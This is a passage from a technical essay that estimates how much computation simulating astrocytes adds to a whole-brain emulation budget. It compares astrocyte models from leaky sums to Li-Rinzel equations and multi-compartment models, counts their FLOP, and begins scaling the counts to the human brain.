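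To show that an astrocyte can control a single synapse, researchers would have to raise or block calcium in one leaflet and find that one synapse changed while others on the same leaflet did not. To link this control to behavior, they would have to do the same at many chosen synapses in an awake animal without disturbing the rest of each astrocyte.

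## Deciding which astrocyte signals to put in the budget

Nobody has yet shown an astrocyte changing one synapse without affecting its neighbors, so anyone estimating the astrocyte term has to choose a role for these cells on incomplete evidence. That choice determines how many separate values a model stores for each cell. The counts below are for a rat hippocampal astrocyte that touches 140,000 synapses.

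| Role | Values per astrocyte | Evidence that would justify it |
|---|---|---|
| No separate term | 0 | Astrocytes change nothing that neurons do, or the baseline already covers their effect |
| Slow control signal | 1, or fewer if cells share a value | Behavior depends on astrocytes, and one average for the cell is enough to reproduce it |
| Microdomain signals | About 200 to 27,000 | Parts of one astrocyte treat groups of synapses differently, and averaging them loses an ability |
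| Synapse signals | About 140,000 | An astrocyte can adjust one synapse on a leaflet without the others, and the brain makes use of this |

### What the evidence favors

We could safely leave astrocytes out if their calcium signals only reflected earlier neuronal activity. Some of the data from Rupprecht and colleagues are consistent with this. Changes in neuronal firing, movement and pupil size came before the astrocytes' shared calcium signal, and the team found no sign that the signal affected any of them afterwards. But an astrocyte could make synapses easier to modify during learning without changing any of those measures. The zebrafish results are also hard to explain if astrocytes are passive. According to Quanta Magazine, larvae never gave up swimming after Misha Ahrens's team disabled their astrocytes with a laser, and they stopped right away when the team activated the cells.

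Most of the behavioral experiments are consistent with astrocytes providing a slow control signal. The review *The computational power of the human brain* notes that neurons distinguish stimuli within a few milliseconds, which is too fast for astrocyte calcium signals. The review suggests that astrocytes could instead adjust gain, meaning how strongly neurons respond to a given input, over the seconds that attention and decisions take.

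Such a signal might be simple to compute. Rupprecht's running total, which has one adjustable time constant, predicted the shared signal at least as well as a regression that used many points in time. But the running total describes only the activity that astrocytes share, and the team also saw local events in single cells.

One value per astrocyte may be too few. In *Multi-timescale Computation by Astrocytes*, Li, Gong and colleagues (2026) recorded slow ramps and brief bursts of calcium in the astrocytes around the cerebellum's output neurons while mice learned to move between two zones for a sugar reward. Blocking alpha-1 noradrenaline receptors weakened only the ramps, and blocking alpha-2 receptors weakened only the bursts. Stimulating the astrocytes with light as mice crossed the zones impaired learning, but stimulating them every ten seconds regardless of behavior did not, so the timing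 of the fast signal seems to matter. Because the optical fibers collected light from many cells at once, the study supports counting a fast value and a slow value for a patch of tissue, but provides little evidence about individual microdomains.

The anatomical evidence for microdomain signals is stronger than the behavioral evidence. According to the press release *Astrocytes, the unexpected conductors of brain networks*, calcium in a leaflet domain promotes the release of substances that can regulate the synapses inside the leaflet, so neighboring groups of synapses could be regulated differently.

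But local activity often spreads. *A spatial threshold for astrocyte calcium surge* measured how astrocytes in mouse cortex responded to electrical stimulation of a hind paw. About three-quarters of the astrocytes that responded did so in both the branches and the cell body, and a fifth in the branches alone. The stimulation lasted 20 seconds, so it may have produced more whole-cell activity than ordinary touch would.

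The best central estimate therefore assumes one or a few slow control signals per astrocyte. Microdomain signals are plausible enough to include in a high estimate. Separate signals for each synapse have the least support, because most synapses share a leaflet with other synapses.

Using one value for a whole region would take even less computation, but the size of the region would be hard to choose. Eve Marder, a neuroscientist who studies a circuit of about 30 neurons in crabs and their relatives, notes in Open Philanthropy's *A conversation with Professor Eve Marder, May/June 2020* (2020) that a neuromodulator travels further when neurons release more of it. Giving each astrocyte its own value lets the affected area grow and shrink.

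### The argument from slowness

In *Whole Brain Emulation*, Sandberg and Bostrom (2008) gave an early version of the argument that slow signals take little computation to simulate. They wrote that representing glia as finely as neurons would require at least ten times the storage. But glial calcium changes over seconds, so the simulation could use longer time steps for glia, and the computation would grow "far less steeply."

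Carlsmith accepts this as a rule of thumb, but notes that a signal can be slow in several ways:

| Length of time | Astrocyte example | Consequence for a model |
|---|---|---|
| To trigger a signal | 0.12 s for the fastest calcium responses | A delay to reproduce |
| To reach the target | About 6.5 s from the outer branches to the cell's center | A delay to reproduce |
| To take effect | Up to 20 s for noradrenaline to weaken mouse synapses through astrocytes | A delay to reproduce |
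| Between signals | About 7 s or more between long events at one spot on a branch | How often an event-driven model does any work |
| How long the effect lasts | Up to 2 min for the weakened synapses | How long the model must keep a value |

The update rate of a clock-driven model depends on how fast the signal changes once it has begun and how precisely the model has to time it. It doesn't depend on these delays, because a model can reproduce even a long delay by storing a value and using it later. Most astrocyte signals also change slowly once they have begun. Gong, Pasqualetti and colleagues (2024) report in *Astrocytes as a mechanism for contextually-guided network dynamics and function* that about 9% of spontaneous calcium events unfold over hundreds of milliseconds, while most take seconds.

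Suppose an astrocyte's calcium rises steadily to its peak over one second, and a model updates the value 10 times per second and holds it fixed in between. The error is at most a tenth of the full rise and averages half that. An event that peaks in 0.2 seconds would need 50 updates per second for the same accuracy. A spiking neuron model needs 1,000 or more because a spike lasts only about a millisecond, so each astrocyte value needs roughly 20 to 100 times fewer updates than a neuron's voltage.

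The comparison with synapses comes out the other way. The baseline updates a synapse only when a spike arrives, which happens 0.1 to 1 times per second. An astrocyte value updated 10 times per second needs 10 to 100 times as many updates as that. For the territory of one rat astrocyte, the updates per second are:

- **Spikes through synapses:** 140,000 × 0.1 to 1 = 14,000 to 140,000
- **One control signal:** 1 × 10 = 10
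- **Microdomain signals:** 200 to 27,000 × 10 = 2,000 to 270,000
- **Synapse signals:** 140,000 × 10 = 1.4 million

Astrocyte signals change slowly, so updating a single control signal takes almost no computation. But a clock-driven model with a separate astrocyte value for every synapse would still do more updates for the astrocyte than for the synapses themselves.

### Ways that slow signals could still be expensive

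In Open Philanthropy's *Discussions with Dr. Adam Marblestone, 2019-2020* (2020), Marblestone, then a researcher at Google DeepMind, raises the possibility that neuropeptides are so numerous, and interact in such complex ways, that modeling them takes a lot of computation even though each acts slowly. The brain has fewer astrocytes than neurons, so astrocyte signals could be this numerous only if each microdomain or synapse had its own signals.

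The chemistry inside each astrocyte would add a lot of computation only if its signals interacted in complicated ways. Li and colleagues suggest that astrocytes might split several neuromodulators into fast and slow signals, which would give them a large number of combinations. With four neuromodulators at two speeds each, a model would update only eight values, even though eight on-or-off values have 2⁸ = 256 combinations. Marblestone saw no evidence that including glia would change estimates by orders of magnitude, though that was before the leaflet findings of 2025.

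A model may also have to calculate frequently to decide whether a rare event happens. Marblestone's example is a learning rule that strengthens a synapse if both its neurons were active and dopamine arrived within about three seconds. Under such a rule, the synapse sets a temporary flag when the neurons fire. Setting the flag correctly could take a lot of fast computation, even if the flag has no effect until later.

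The closest equivalent in astrocytes is the calcium surge that spreads through the whole cell. *A spatial threshold for astrocyte calcium surge* divided each astrocyte's branches into squares 4.3 micrometers wide and found that the cell body usually responded once about 23% of the squares were active. In cells that reached this threshold, the squares became active an average of 4.4 seconds apart, so checking for activity ten times per second would be more than enough.

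Including the surge adds more to the number of values than to the update rate. An astrocyte 50 micrometers across would contain about 106 such squares in a single image plane (π × 25² ÷ 4.3²), and a model might need a value for each to predict a surge. An estimate of the total might also be enough, because the threshold is not very sharp and accounted for only 42% of the variation in whether the cell body responded.

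An astrocyte that had to compare spikes a few milliseconds apart would need much faster updates. The calcium recordings contain no sign of such comparisons, although a faster chemical step before the calcium rise might not show up in them.

Marder doubts that modelers can separate fast and slow processes. They did so partly because early computers could not simulate long periods in short time steps, and they came to believe that the biology was separated in the same way. In a real circuit, slow processes constantly change the conditions in which fast ones operate. A model that computes the fast activity, switches to a new slow state and then computes again would miss the smooth transition between slow states. Marder gives the example of an animal that has to keep its balance and go on breathing as it speeds up from a walk to a run.

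This is a good objection to holding an astrocyte's value fixed for long periods. It is much weaker against updating the value ten times per second while the neurons run in millisecond steps and always use the latest value. If even those small jumps were too abrupt, the model could interpolate between updates.

Gong and colleagues' model shows how strongly fast and slow parts can interact. It has one equation for each of two neurons, the two synapses between them and an astrocyte that changes 100 times more slowly than the rest. When the astrocyte's output drifts past a certain level, one of the neurons' steady patterns of activity ceases to exist, which can push them into another. Near that level, a small error in the astrocyte's value could make them switch too early or too late, so Marder's warning still applies there. The researchers chose the 100-fold difference themselves, so the model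 shows what a slow astrocyte could do but not how strongly real astrocytes interact with neurons.

The model also has to apply the astrocyte's value to the synapses. If the value scales every synapse in the territory, each arriving spike requires one extra multiplication. For the rat astrocyte, this adds 14,000 to 140,000 multiplications per second, compared with 10 updates of the value itself. Most of the computation for a slow control signal could therefore come from applying it to the synapses.

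### Costs that the learning budget may already cover

The baseline may already include those multiplications. Carlsmith lists interactions with glia among the influences on how synapses change, and budgets between less than 1 and 100 FLOP per spike through a synapse for learning. He notes that this budget may already cover some of what neuromodulators do. The same is true of astrocytes that act by adjusting plasticity, so giving them a full separate term could count some operations twice.

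The equation that Gong's team uses for a synapse shows where the overlap lies. Leaving out a constant that sets the speed, it is:

Rate of change of weight = −b × weight + c × (sender's activity × receiver's activity) + d × astrocyte output

Here b, c and d are constants. The synapse's weight fades over time, changes when the two neurons are active together, and shifts with the astrocyte's output. The astrocyte's effect adds one multiplication and one addition to each synapse update, which a learning budget of 10 FLOP could cover. A budget based on synapses does not cover the separate equation that produces the astrocyte's output, so only that equation clearly belongs in the astrocyte term.

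D-serine could be treated in much the same way. It affects how readily a synapse can learn, and some learning rules already include an outside signal with that effect. Adenosine is harder to classify because its weakening of synapses fades within minutes. But Carlsmith's budget also covers short-term changes in synaptic strength, which Sandberg and Bostrom estimate require one to three extra variables per synapse.

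The risk of double counting depends on the baseline. Carlsmith's low estimate allows one FLOP per spike for transmission and less than one for learning, so it may not already include an extra multiplication on every spike, which would roughly double it. The high estimate allows 100 FLOP per spike for each, partly to cover complications like this one, so adding the multiplication there could count it twice.

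Some proposed astrocyte roles would not fit in the learning budget. Li and colleagues suggest that astrocytes act as critics, the part of a learning system that judges how well things are going while another part chooses actions. They trained an artificial network with 16 neuron units and 16 astrocyte units on a task like the one they gave mice, and the astrocyte units developed fast and slow signals. If the brain needed as many critics as neurons, a budget for adjusting synapses would not cover them. But the team designed the astrocyte units to act as critics, so the network's success is weak evidence that real astrocytes do.

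### When to add a term

Imagine a model that includes astrocytes and performs as well as a brain. One could then decide what to budget for by simplifying it:

1. Fix the astrocyte values at a constant level. If the model can still do and learn everything it could before, add no term.
2. If it can't, replace them with something the baseline already computes, such as the recent average firing rate. If that restores performance, add no term.
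3. If that fails too, find the smallest number of values that works, trying one per region, then one per astrocyte, one per microdomain and one per synapse.
4. Add the cost of updating those values. Add the cost of applying them to synapses only if the baseline has not already allowed for it.

Nobody can run this test on a whole brain, but some experiments approximate parts of it. Raising D-serine broadly restored LTP near astrocytes whose calcium Henneberger's team had held constant. It also restored object memory in mice whose astrocytes lacked the CB1 receptor. A model might therefore need only a constant D-serine level for these functions, though other tasks might depend on D-serine rising and falling at particular times or places.

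The shared calcium signal that Rupprecht's team recorded might not need a term either. It follows pupil size almost immediately, so a model that already represents arousal could perhaps use that value instead. The zebrafish's running total of failed swims seems to need a term. Neurons signal the failures, but the total appears to build up in the astroglia, and the model has to store it. One value for a large group of cells would probably be enough.

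The test also helps decide whether to count maintenance work. The review *Emerging roles of astrocytes in hippocampal circuitry and behavior* describes how noradrenaline makes hippocampal astrocytes release lactate, which supports neurons while they form memories. Simulated neurons do not need fuel, so the model needs no term for a steady supply of lactate. If changes in the supply helped determine which experiences the brain stored, the model would have to include them.

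## Choosing an astrocyte model and counting its operations

The simplest published astrocyte model keeps one running total of recent synaptic activity per cell. The most common one follows the chemistry of calcium release. The most detailed one reconstructs the cell's shape and computes tens of thousands of pieces separately. Anyone can count a model's operations from its public equations. The worked examples below do this for the same rat hippocampal astrocyte as before.

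### A leaky sum that scales synapses

The smallest useful model stores a single number, S, that rises with nearby synaptic activity and drains away. Rupprecht's leaky integrator, with its time constant of 6.8 seconds, is a model of this kind. With an update every 0.1 seconds, it needs one line, and a second line turns S into an effect on synapses:

- S = 0.985 × (previous S) + new input
- g = 1 + a × S

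The factor 0.985 is the share of S that remains after 0.1 seconds (e^(−0.1/6.8)). The new input is the total of the spikes since the last update. Each synapse in the astrocyte's territory multiplies its strength by g, and the constant a sets the size and direction of the effect. The 23% weakening in Lefton's slices would correspond to a g of 0.77. The two lines use two multiplications and two additions, so ten updates per second require 40 FLOP/s.

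*The Causal Role of Astrocytes in Slow-Wave Rhythmogenesis* (Kozachkov and Michmizos, 2017) used an astrocyte model almost this simple. Its network had a chain of astrocytes spaced 50 micrometers apart, each serving four neurons. A calcium wave of fixed shape started every ten seconds and traveled along the chain at 25 micrometers per second. Where calcium passed a threshold, a gate f rose toward 1 and then decayed over about 4 seconds, and the model multiplied each synapse's transmitter release by (1 − f). The astrocytes also sent slow inward currents to the neurons.

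The neurons' firing rate then rose and fell at 0.1 and 0.5 cycles per second. Both rhythms follow from the settings, since one wave every ten seconds is 0.1 per second and 25 ÷ 50 = 0.5. The result shows that an astrocyte needs little computation to impose a slow rhythm on a network. It is poor evidence that real astrocytes do so, because the modelers chose the timing of the waves.

### The Li-Rinzel equations

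A running sum doesn't model the cell's chemistry, so it cannot produce a sudden calcium surge or a pause afterwards while the receptors recover. The usual model for those is Li and Rinzel's, published in 1994 as a simplification of earlier work by De Young and Keizer. It describes calcium moving between the cytosol and the endoplasmic reticulum (ER), the cell's calcium store. The version below comes from NEST, an open-source program for simulating large networks of spiking neurons, and adds an equation for the messenger IP3 so that spikes can drive the astrocyte.

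**Calcium**

- dC/dt = R − P + L
- R = r × v₁ × (m × n × h)³ × (E − C)
- P = v₂ × C² ÷ (K₅² + C²)
- L = r × v₃ × (E − C)
- E = (T − C) ÷ r
- m = I ÷ (I + K₁)
- n = C ÷ (C + K₃)

**Receptor gate**

- dh/dt = α × (1 − h) − β × h
- α = k × K₄ × (I + K₁) ÷ (I + K₂)
- β = k × C

**IP3**

- dI/dt = (I₀ − I) ÷ τ + Δ × J

The model stores only C, h and I from one step to the next and calculates everything else from them. The symbols have these meanings, with NEST's default values converted to seconds:

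| Symbol | Meaning | Default |
|---|---|---|
| C, E | Calcium concentration in the cytosol and in the ER | Varies |
| I | IP3 concentration in the cytosol | Varies |
| h | Fraction of IP3 receptors that calcium has not inactivated | Varies |
| R, P, L | Calcium release through receptors, pumping back into the ER, and leak out of it | Varies |
| m, n | How far IP3 and calcium each open the receptors, from 0 to 1 | Varies |
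| α, β | Rates at which receptors recover from inactivation and enter it | Varies |
| J | Weighted sum of arriving spikes | Varies |
| r | Volume of the ER divided by that of the cytosol | 0.185 |
| T | Total calcium, as a concentration if all of it were in the cytosol | 2 µM |
| v₁ | Maximum release rate | 6 per second |
| v₂ | Maximum pumping rate | 0.9 µM per second |
| v₃ | Leak rate | 0.11 per second |
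| K₁, K₂ | Constants for IP3 binding to the receptor | 0.13 and 0.943 µM |
| K₃, K₄ | Constants for calcium opening and inactivating the receptor | 0.082 and 1.049 µM |
| K₅ | Calcium level at which the pump runs at half speed | 0.1 µM |
| k | Speed at which calcium inactivates the receptor | 0.2 per µM per second |
| I₀ | Resting IP3 concentration | 0.16 µM |
| τ | Time constant of IP3 decay | 7.1 seconds |
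| Δ | Rise in IP3 for each unit of input | 0.0002 µM |

These equations produce a surge because rising calcium increases n, which releases more calcium. Rising calcium also increases β, so h slowly falls and the release stops.

The IP3 equation is a leaky sum of spikes, and its default time constant of 7.1 seconds is close to the 6.8 seconds that fitted Rupprecht's recordings. The Li-Rinzel model in effect passes the simple model's running total through two more equations.

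Other models extend this core. *Glutamate regulation of calcium and IP3 oscillating and pulsating dynamics in astrocytes* (2009) keeps three stored variables but describes in more detail how the cell makes and breaks down IP3. *The Neuromorphic Supremacy* (2026) uses a closely related model, with extra terms for calcium crossing the outer membrane and for calcium and IP3 diffusing between neighboring astrocytes. If each astrocyte had four neighbors, that diffusion would add about 18 FLOP per update. Each substance would need four subtractions, three additions, a multiplication, and one more addition to put the result into its equation.

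### Counting one update

The simplest way to advance such equations is Euler's method, which multiplies each rate of change by the length of the time step and adds the result to the old value. The table counts the operations in one Euler step, assuming that the program calculates fixed combinations such as r × v₁ once at the start and replaces division by a constant with multiplication by its reciprocal.

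| Line | Additions, subtractions and multiplications | Divisions |
|---|---|---|
| E and then E − C | 3 | 0 |
| m | 1 | 1 |
| n | 1 | 1 |
| R | 6 | 0 |
| P | 3 | 1 |
| L | 1 | 0 |
| Rate of change of C, then new C | 4 | 0 |
| α, reusing I + K₁ from m | 2 | 1 |
| β | 1 | 0 |
| Rate of change of h, then new h | 6 | 0 |
| Rate of change of I without spikes, then new I | 4 | 0 |
| **Total** | **32** | **4** |

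Powers add few operations here. Squaring takes one multiplication and cubing takes two, and cubing the product m × n × h once replaces cubing m, n and h separately.

How divisions are counted affects the total more. Carlsmith's definition of a FLOP counts a division as one operation, which would make the total 36. But hardware often builds a division out of simpler steps. One standard method looks up a rough value for 1 ÷ x and refines it, using two multiplications and a subtraction each time. With three refinements and a final multiplication, each division takes 10 FLOP, so the update takes 32 + 4 × 10 = 72 FLOP.

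The model also has to turn calcium into an output. A gain such as g = 1 + a × C adds 2 FLOP. NEST instead calculates a slow inward current from the logarithm of the calcium level above a threshold, according to its *astrocyte_lr_1994* documentation. If the logarithm takes 20 FLOP, this output adds about 23 FLOP, bringing the total to 95. Rounding to 100 FLOP per update is enough for either output.

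### How long a time step can be

The fastest process in the equations limits the time step. With NEST's default values, IP3 relaxes at 0.14 per second. Near rest, the receptor gate relaxes at about 0.08 per second, and the leak is similarly slow. The pump changes calcium much faster. It responds most sharply when C is a little below K₅, where it removes a small excess of calcium at a rate of 0.65 × v₂ ÷ K₅ = 5.8 per second.

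At that rate, 56% of the excess should remain after 0.1 seconds. A single Euler step of 0.1 seconds leaves 42%, while ten steps of 0.01 seconds leave 55%. Steps longer than 2 ÷ 5.8 = 0.34 seconds fail because each one overshoots by more than the excess it should reduce.

Release can be faster still, since calcium opens the channels that release it. If IP3 had fully opened the receptors and none were inactivated, a small rise in calcium would grow at a rate of about 25 per second. At the resting IP3 level, the maximum growth rate is about 4 per second. With a step of 0.01 seconds, the rise would grow by a quarter per step even in the extreme case. The Li-Rinzel model therefore needs about 100 updates per second with this method, ten times as many as the leaky sum. At 100 FLOP per update, it requires 10,000 FLOP/s.

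Different settings can change this requirement drastically. The NEST example script *Random balanced network with astrocytes* sets the IP3 time constant to 2 milliseconds instead of 7.1 seconds, so Euler's method would fail with any step longer than 4 milliseconds. IP3 doesn't need to decay that quickly to explain the calcium recordings, so this example is a reason to check a model's settings before counting its updates, but not to raise the estimate.

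### Running the astrocyte on its own clock

The astrocyte equations can keep a 10-millisecond step while the neurons run in steps of 1 millisecond or less. The calculation goes as follows:

1. When a spike reaches a synapse, the program adds the spike's weight to an input total for the surrounding astrocyte.
2. Every 10 milliseconds, it uses that total to raise IP3, updates C, h and I, and sets the total back to zero.
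3. It calculates a new gain g from the calcium level, and synapses use this value until the next update.

The loss of accuracy is small. A spike's effect on the astrocyte may be delayed by up to 10 milliseconds, while the fastest recorded calcium responses take 120 milliseconds to begin. The program also ignores the decay of IP3 within each interval, which should be 0.14% (0.01 ÷ 7.1) for IP3 from a spike at the start.

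This works as long as the astrocyte's output also changes slowly, as a gain that follows calcium does. Slow inward currents are harder to handle because they rise over tens of milliseconds. Steps of 10 milliseconds would roughly capture that rise, but steps of 100 milliseconds could miss it.

### Sensing spikes and applying the feedback

The 10,000 FLOP/s for the equations leaves out the two links between the astrocyte and its synapses. Sensing a spike takes one addition to the input total, and applying the feedback takes one multiplication of the synapse's strength by g. This adds 2 FLOP per spike through a synapse.

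At 14,000 to 140,000 spikes per second, the links require 28,000 to 280,000 FLOP/s, roughly 3 to 30 times as much as the calcium equations. The baseline may already include the multiplication, but the addition updates a total that an ordinary synapse model does not keep.

Rewriting every synapse's stored strength whenever g changes would cost more, since even ten updates per second would take 1.4 million multiplications.

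The sensing link could require less than one addition per spike through a synapse. If an axon makes several synapses within one astrocyte's territory, a single addition can account for a spike's arrival at all of them. If the model has a separate total for each microdomain, this saving applies only to synapses that share a microdomain.

Operations for a slow inward current are counted per time step instead of per spike, because the current adds to the neuron's voltage whether or not a spike arrives. Suppose ten astrocytes send current to a neuron, and the program multiplies each current by a connection strength and adds it every 0.1 milliseconds. This takes 10 × 2 × 10,000 = 200,000 FLOP/s per neuron. Updating the currents every 10 milliseconds would reduce this to 2,000 FLOP/s.

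### Thousands of compartments

A single Li-Rinzel model gives the whole astrocyte one calcium level, so it cannot represent activity in separate branches. *Disentangling astroglial physiology with a realistic cell model in silico* (Savtchenko, Bard and colleagues, 2018) describes a program called ASTRO that divides an astrocyte into 35,000 to 45,000 small cylindrical compartments.

The team traced the thick branches of astrocytes in the rat hippocampus from light microscope images. The finest branches are too thin to trace this way, so the team measured fragments of them under an electron microscope and generated thousands of artificial branches from cylinders, with the same statistics. They added these branches until the model cell filled as much of the tissue as a real one. To check that the cylinders behaved like the irregular originals, they released simulated particles at one end of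 each shape and timed their arrival at the other. Most pairs matched closely, and small changes to the cylinders' diameters corrected the rest. However, the toolkit paper *CellRemorph* describes cylinders as a poorer fit for astrocytes than for neurons.

In ASTRO, calcium diffuses along each branch and between a central core and four shells around it. Pumps, stores and calcium-binding proteins also affect its concentration. The concentration of IP3 is the same everywhere. Savtchenko and colleagues routinely ran the full calcium simulations on a cluster of 12 computers.

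If a model at this level of detail has 40,000 compartments and each takes 100 FLOP to update, one update of the cell takes 4 million FLOP, and 100 updates per second require 4e8 FLOP/s. The 100 FLOP is enough for the Li-Rinzel equations and an exchange of calcium with two neighbors. Separate equations for the core and all four shells would multiply the total by five.

Diffusion can make the operation count far higher. A simple method that calculates each new value from the old ones fails if the time step exceeds (compartment length)² ÷ (2 × diffusion coefficient). ASTRO's coefficient for calcium is 300 square micrometers per second. If the compartments are 0.06 micrometers long, like the tissue sections the team measured, the limit is 0.0036 ÷ 600 = 6 millionths of a second. Simulating the cell would then take about 170,000 updates per second and nearly 7e11 FLOP/s. Most of that would come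 from a poor choice of method, because implicit methods avoid the limit by solving for all the new values together, which on a branching tree takes only a few more operations per compartment.

The ASTRO results suggest that a model can omit some details to reduce computation. Local glutamate uptake changed the membrane voltage by only about 0.2 millivolts across the cell, which suggests that a model of signaling can leave out the astrocyte's voltage. Two cells with different main branches also behaved much alike when their fine branches had the same statistics, so a model probably doesn't need the exact shape of every astrocyte.

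The arrangement of calcium sources mattered more. Splitting the same total IP3 activity into separate clusters produced new local calcium events. In another simulation, channels within a cluster opened about 3 milliseconds apart, yet the simulated fluorescent signal resembled the slow events in real recordings. Calcium may therefore change faster at its source than a fluorescent indicator shows. Those fast changes would justify shorter time steps only if something that affects synapses responds to them before they blur together.

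A model could also use far fewer than 40,000 compartments. *A NEST-based framework unlocks massively parallel simulation of networks of multi-compartment neurons* reports tests of networks of up to 131,072 neurons with 2 to 512 compartments each. With 512 compartments, an astrocyte model could represent the 200 regions suggested by the axon experiments of Bindocci and colleagues, but not the 27,000 suggested by the leaflet anatomy.

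### What happened when NEST ran both cell types

Few simulation studies have measured how much computer time astrocytes add. Jiang, Aćimović and colleagues did so in *Modeling neuron-astrocyte interactions in neural networks using distributed simulation* (2025), after building the Li-Rinzel model into NEST. Their standard test network had 10,000 neurons and 10,000 astrocytes, and their largest had a million cells in all.

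The program first connects a sending neuron to a receiving neuron. If the connection is excitatory, the program then randomly selects whether to attach an astrocyte from a pool assigned to the receiving neuron. An attached astrocyte gets an input from the sender and sends a slow inward current to the receiver. In NEST's example script, each excitatory connection has a 50% chance of getting an astrocyte, from a pool of ten. Pools can overlap, or they can divide the neurons into separate groups like the territories of real astrocytes.

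To measure how much computing time the calcium equations take, Jiang and colleagues replaced the astrocytes with surrogate cells that ignored spikes and sent out a constant current. The full astrocytes increased the time spent updating cells by 81% to 112%. The team concluded that astrocytes require as much computation as neurons when there are equal numbers of each. The comparison does not include a network without astrocytes, so it doesn't measure the time needed to deliver the currents.

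The result is compatible with the claim that slow signals take little computation, because the simulation did not take advantage of their slowness. It updated both kinds of cell at least once every 0.1 milliseconds by default. At 100 FLOP per update, even Euler's method would use 1 million FLOP/s per astrocyte. NEST used a more accurate method that evaluates the equations six times per step. With the same method and steps of 10 milliseconds, the astrocytes would need a hundredth as many updates, and the added time should fall from about 100% to about 1%.

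Firing rate had little effect on run time. A network whose neurons fired 12 times per second took 7% to 9% longer to simulate than one whose neurons fired 4.8 times per second. Communication between processors had a larger effect. Increasing the pool from 10 astrocytes to 100 lengthened the simulation by 62% on four machines, because more astrocytes had to send their currents to every processor. Simulating 10 seconds of the million-cell network took 293 seconds on five machines with the smaller pool.

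These times are weak evidence of how much computation the links would need in a real brain. The test networks had equal numbers of neurons and astrocytes, and each neuron received about 400 connections from astrocytes, so each astrocyte made about 400 connections on average. A rat hippocampal astrocyte touches 350 times as many synapses. Run time also depends on memory and communication, which a FLOP count leaves out.

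The team also used a smaller network of 500 neurons and 100 astrocytes to study what astrocytes might do. They tried 100,000 combinations of settings for a single astrocyte and kept those whose calcium events had realistic timing and size. In the finished network, neurons that received current from the same astrocyte fired in closer synchrony than other neurons. This result depends on astrocytes causing slow inward currents in neurons, and the evidence on gliotransmission leaves that in doubt. But Jiang and colleagues point out that any astrocyte model with the same calcium dynamics would have led to the same conclusion about synchrony, so a model that needs less computation could replace the Li-Rinzel equations if it reproduced those dynamics. The same reasoning would apply to other astrocyte outputs.

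### How far to trust the published models

*Analysis of Network Models with Neuron-Astrocyte Interactions* (Manninen, Aćimović and Linne, 2023) examined 32 models published by the end of 2020. Each had at least two neurons and two astrocytes that affected each other, and each calculated astrocyte calcium explicitly. Only two came with public code, so checking or reusing most of them would require rebuilding them from the printed equations. Only seven papers named the software or programming language. Two models were compared with experiments, one using recordings from rat hippocampal slices and the other using cultured rat neurons.

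The calcium equations were much alike. Manninen and colleagues traced nearly all of them, through models of other cells such as neurons and egg cells, to a single 1991 description of how calcium triggers its own release. Many modelers had changed the parameters little or not at all. The agreement among models mostly reflects copying from the same source, so it doesn't show that several groups independently found the right description of an astrocyte.

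The review's three authors also worked on the NEST model, which addresses several of the criticisms they raised. Its code is public, and the team fitted the astrocytes in the small network to measured calcium events. But the model still uses equations inherited from earlier models, which omit calcium that enters from outside the cell and have no equivalent of the cAMP signal that Dewa's team recorded.

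That uncertainty would matter a great deal to someone predicting how an astrocyte behaves. It matters less for the cost, because a correction would probably add or replace a few equations. The alternatives for one rat astrocyte compare as follows:

| Part of the model | Updates or spikes per second | FLOP for each | FLOP/s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaky sum | 10 | 4 | 40 |
| One set of Li-Rinzel equations | 100 | 100 | 10,000 |
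| 200 to 27,000 separate sets | 100 | 20,000 to 2.7 million | 2e6 to 2.7e8 |
| 40,000 connected compartments | 100 | 4 million | 4e8 |
| Sensing and feedback | 14,000 to 140,000 | 2 | 28,000 to 280,000 |

One set of Li-Rinzel equations is the best choice for a central estimate. The leaky sum may be enough to account for the behavioral experiments, but the Li-Rinzel equations also allow for surges and recovery, and the extra computation hardly affects the estimate. Separate sets for microdomains suit the high estimate. The ASTRO level of detail is useful for testing ideas about the cell's physics, but no experiment shows that the brain's abilities depend on it. Even if the real chemistry needed ten times as many operations as the Li-Rinzel equations, each astrocyte would need only 100,000 FLOP/s with a single set, which is within the range for sensing and feedback alone.

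## Scaling the count to a whole human brain

The per-cell figures so far describe a rat hippocampal astrocyte that touches about 140,000 synapses. Multiplying them by the number of astrocytes in a human brain would count more synapses than the brain contains. An estimate for the whole brain therefore has to count cells and synapses separately:

Astrocyte term = (units × FLOP per update × updates per second) + (spikes through synapses per second × 2)

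A unit is anything the model updates separately, such as a whole astrocyte, one of its compartments, or its contact with one synapse. The second part of the formula includes one FLOP for sensing each spike and one for applying the astrocyte's feedback.

### How many astrocytes and synapses there are

Neuroscientists long believed that the human brain had about ten glia for every neuron, or a trillion in all. Better counting methods brought the estimate down to about one for every neuron. Carlsmith cites a 2016 review by von Bartheld and colleagues that puts the number of glia below 100 billion. *Stress-Induced Depression and Alzheimer’s Disease* gives a range of 40 to 130 billion.

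The true figure is probably well below 100 billion. A 2009 count by Azevedo and colleagues found 84.6 billion non-neuronal cells, but that includes the cells of blood vessels. *Layer-specific cellular composition of mouse primary somatosensory and human temporal cortex* distinguished glia from vascular cells in samples from three human brains. In the outermost layer of the cortex, 56% of cells were glia and 33% were vascular, so vascular cells made up 37% of the non-neuronal cells (33 ÷ 89). In the next layer, they made up 38%.

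Astrocytes are only some of the glia. Carlsmith puts their share at 20% to 40% but warns that the numbers may be questionable. *Human astrocytes* (Vasile, Dossi and Rouach, 2017) cites one study that found 20% in the human cortex and another that found 57% in the cortex of rhesus monkeys. Some of that gap may come from differences in how the two teams identified the cell types.

Taking 20% of 100 billion glia or 40% of 50 billion gives 2e10 astrocytes. The second description would be better if more than a third of the non-neuronal cells are vascular. The total is compatible with a direct count for part of the brain. *Stereological estimation of total cell numbers* reports an average of 4.8 billion astrocytes in the neocortex, the large folded outer part of the brain, in women and 7.8 billion in men, with no difference between the sexes when brain size is equal. The remaining 12 to 15 billion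 astrocytes would have to be elsewhere in the brain.

The number of neurons is also uncertain. Goriely (2024), in *Eighty-six billion and counting*, argues that the usual figure of 86 billion cannot be properly justified and that the evidence is consistent with anything from 61 to 99 billion. Carlsmith's figure of 1e11 could therefore be up to 64% too high, a small error compared with the others in this estimate.

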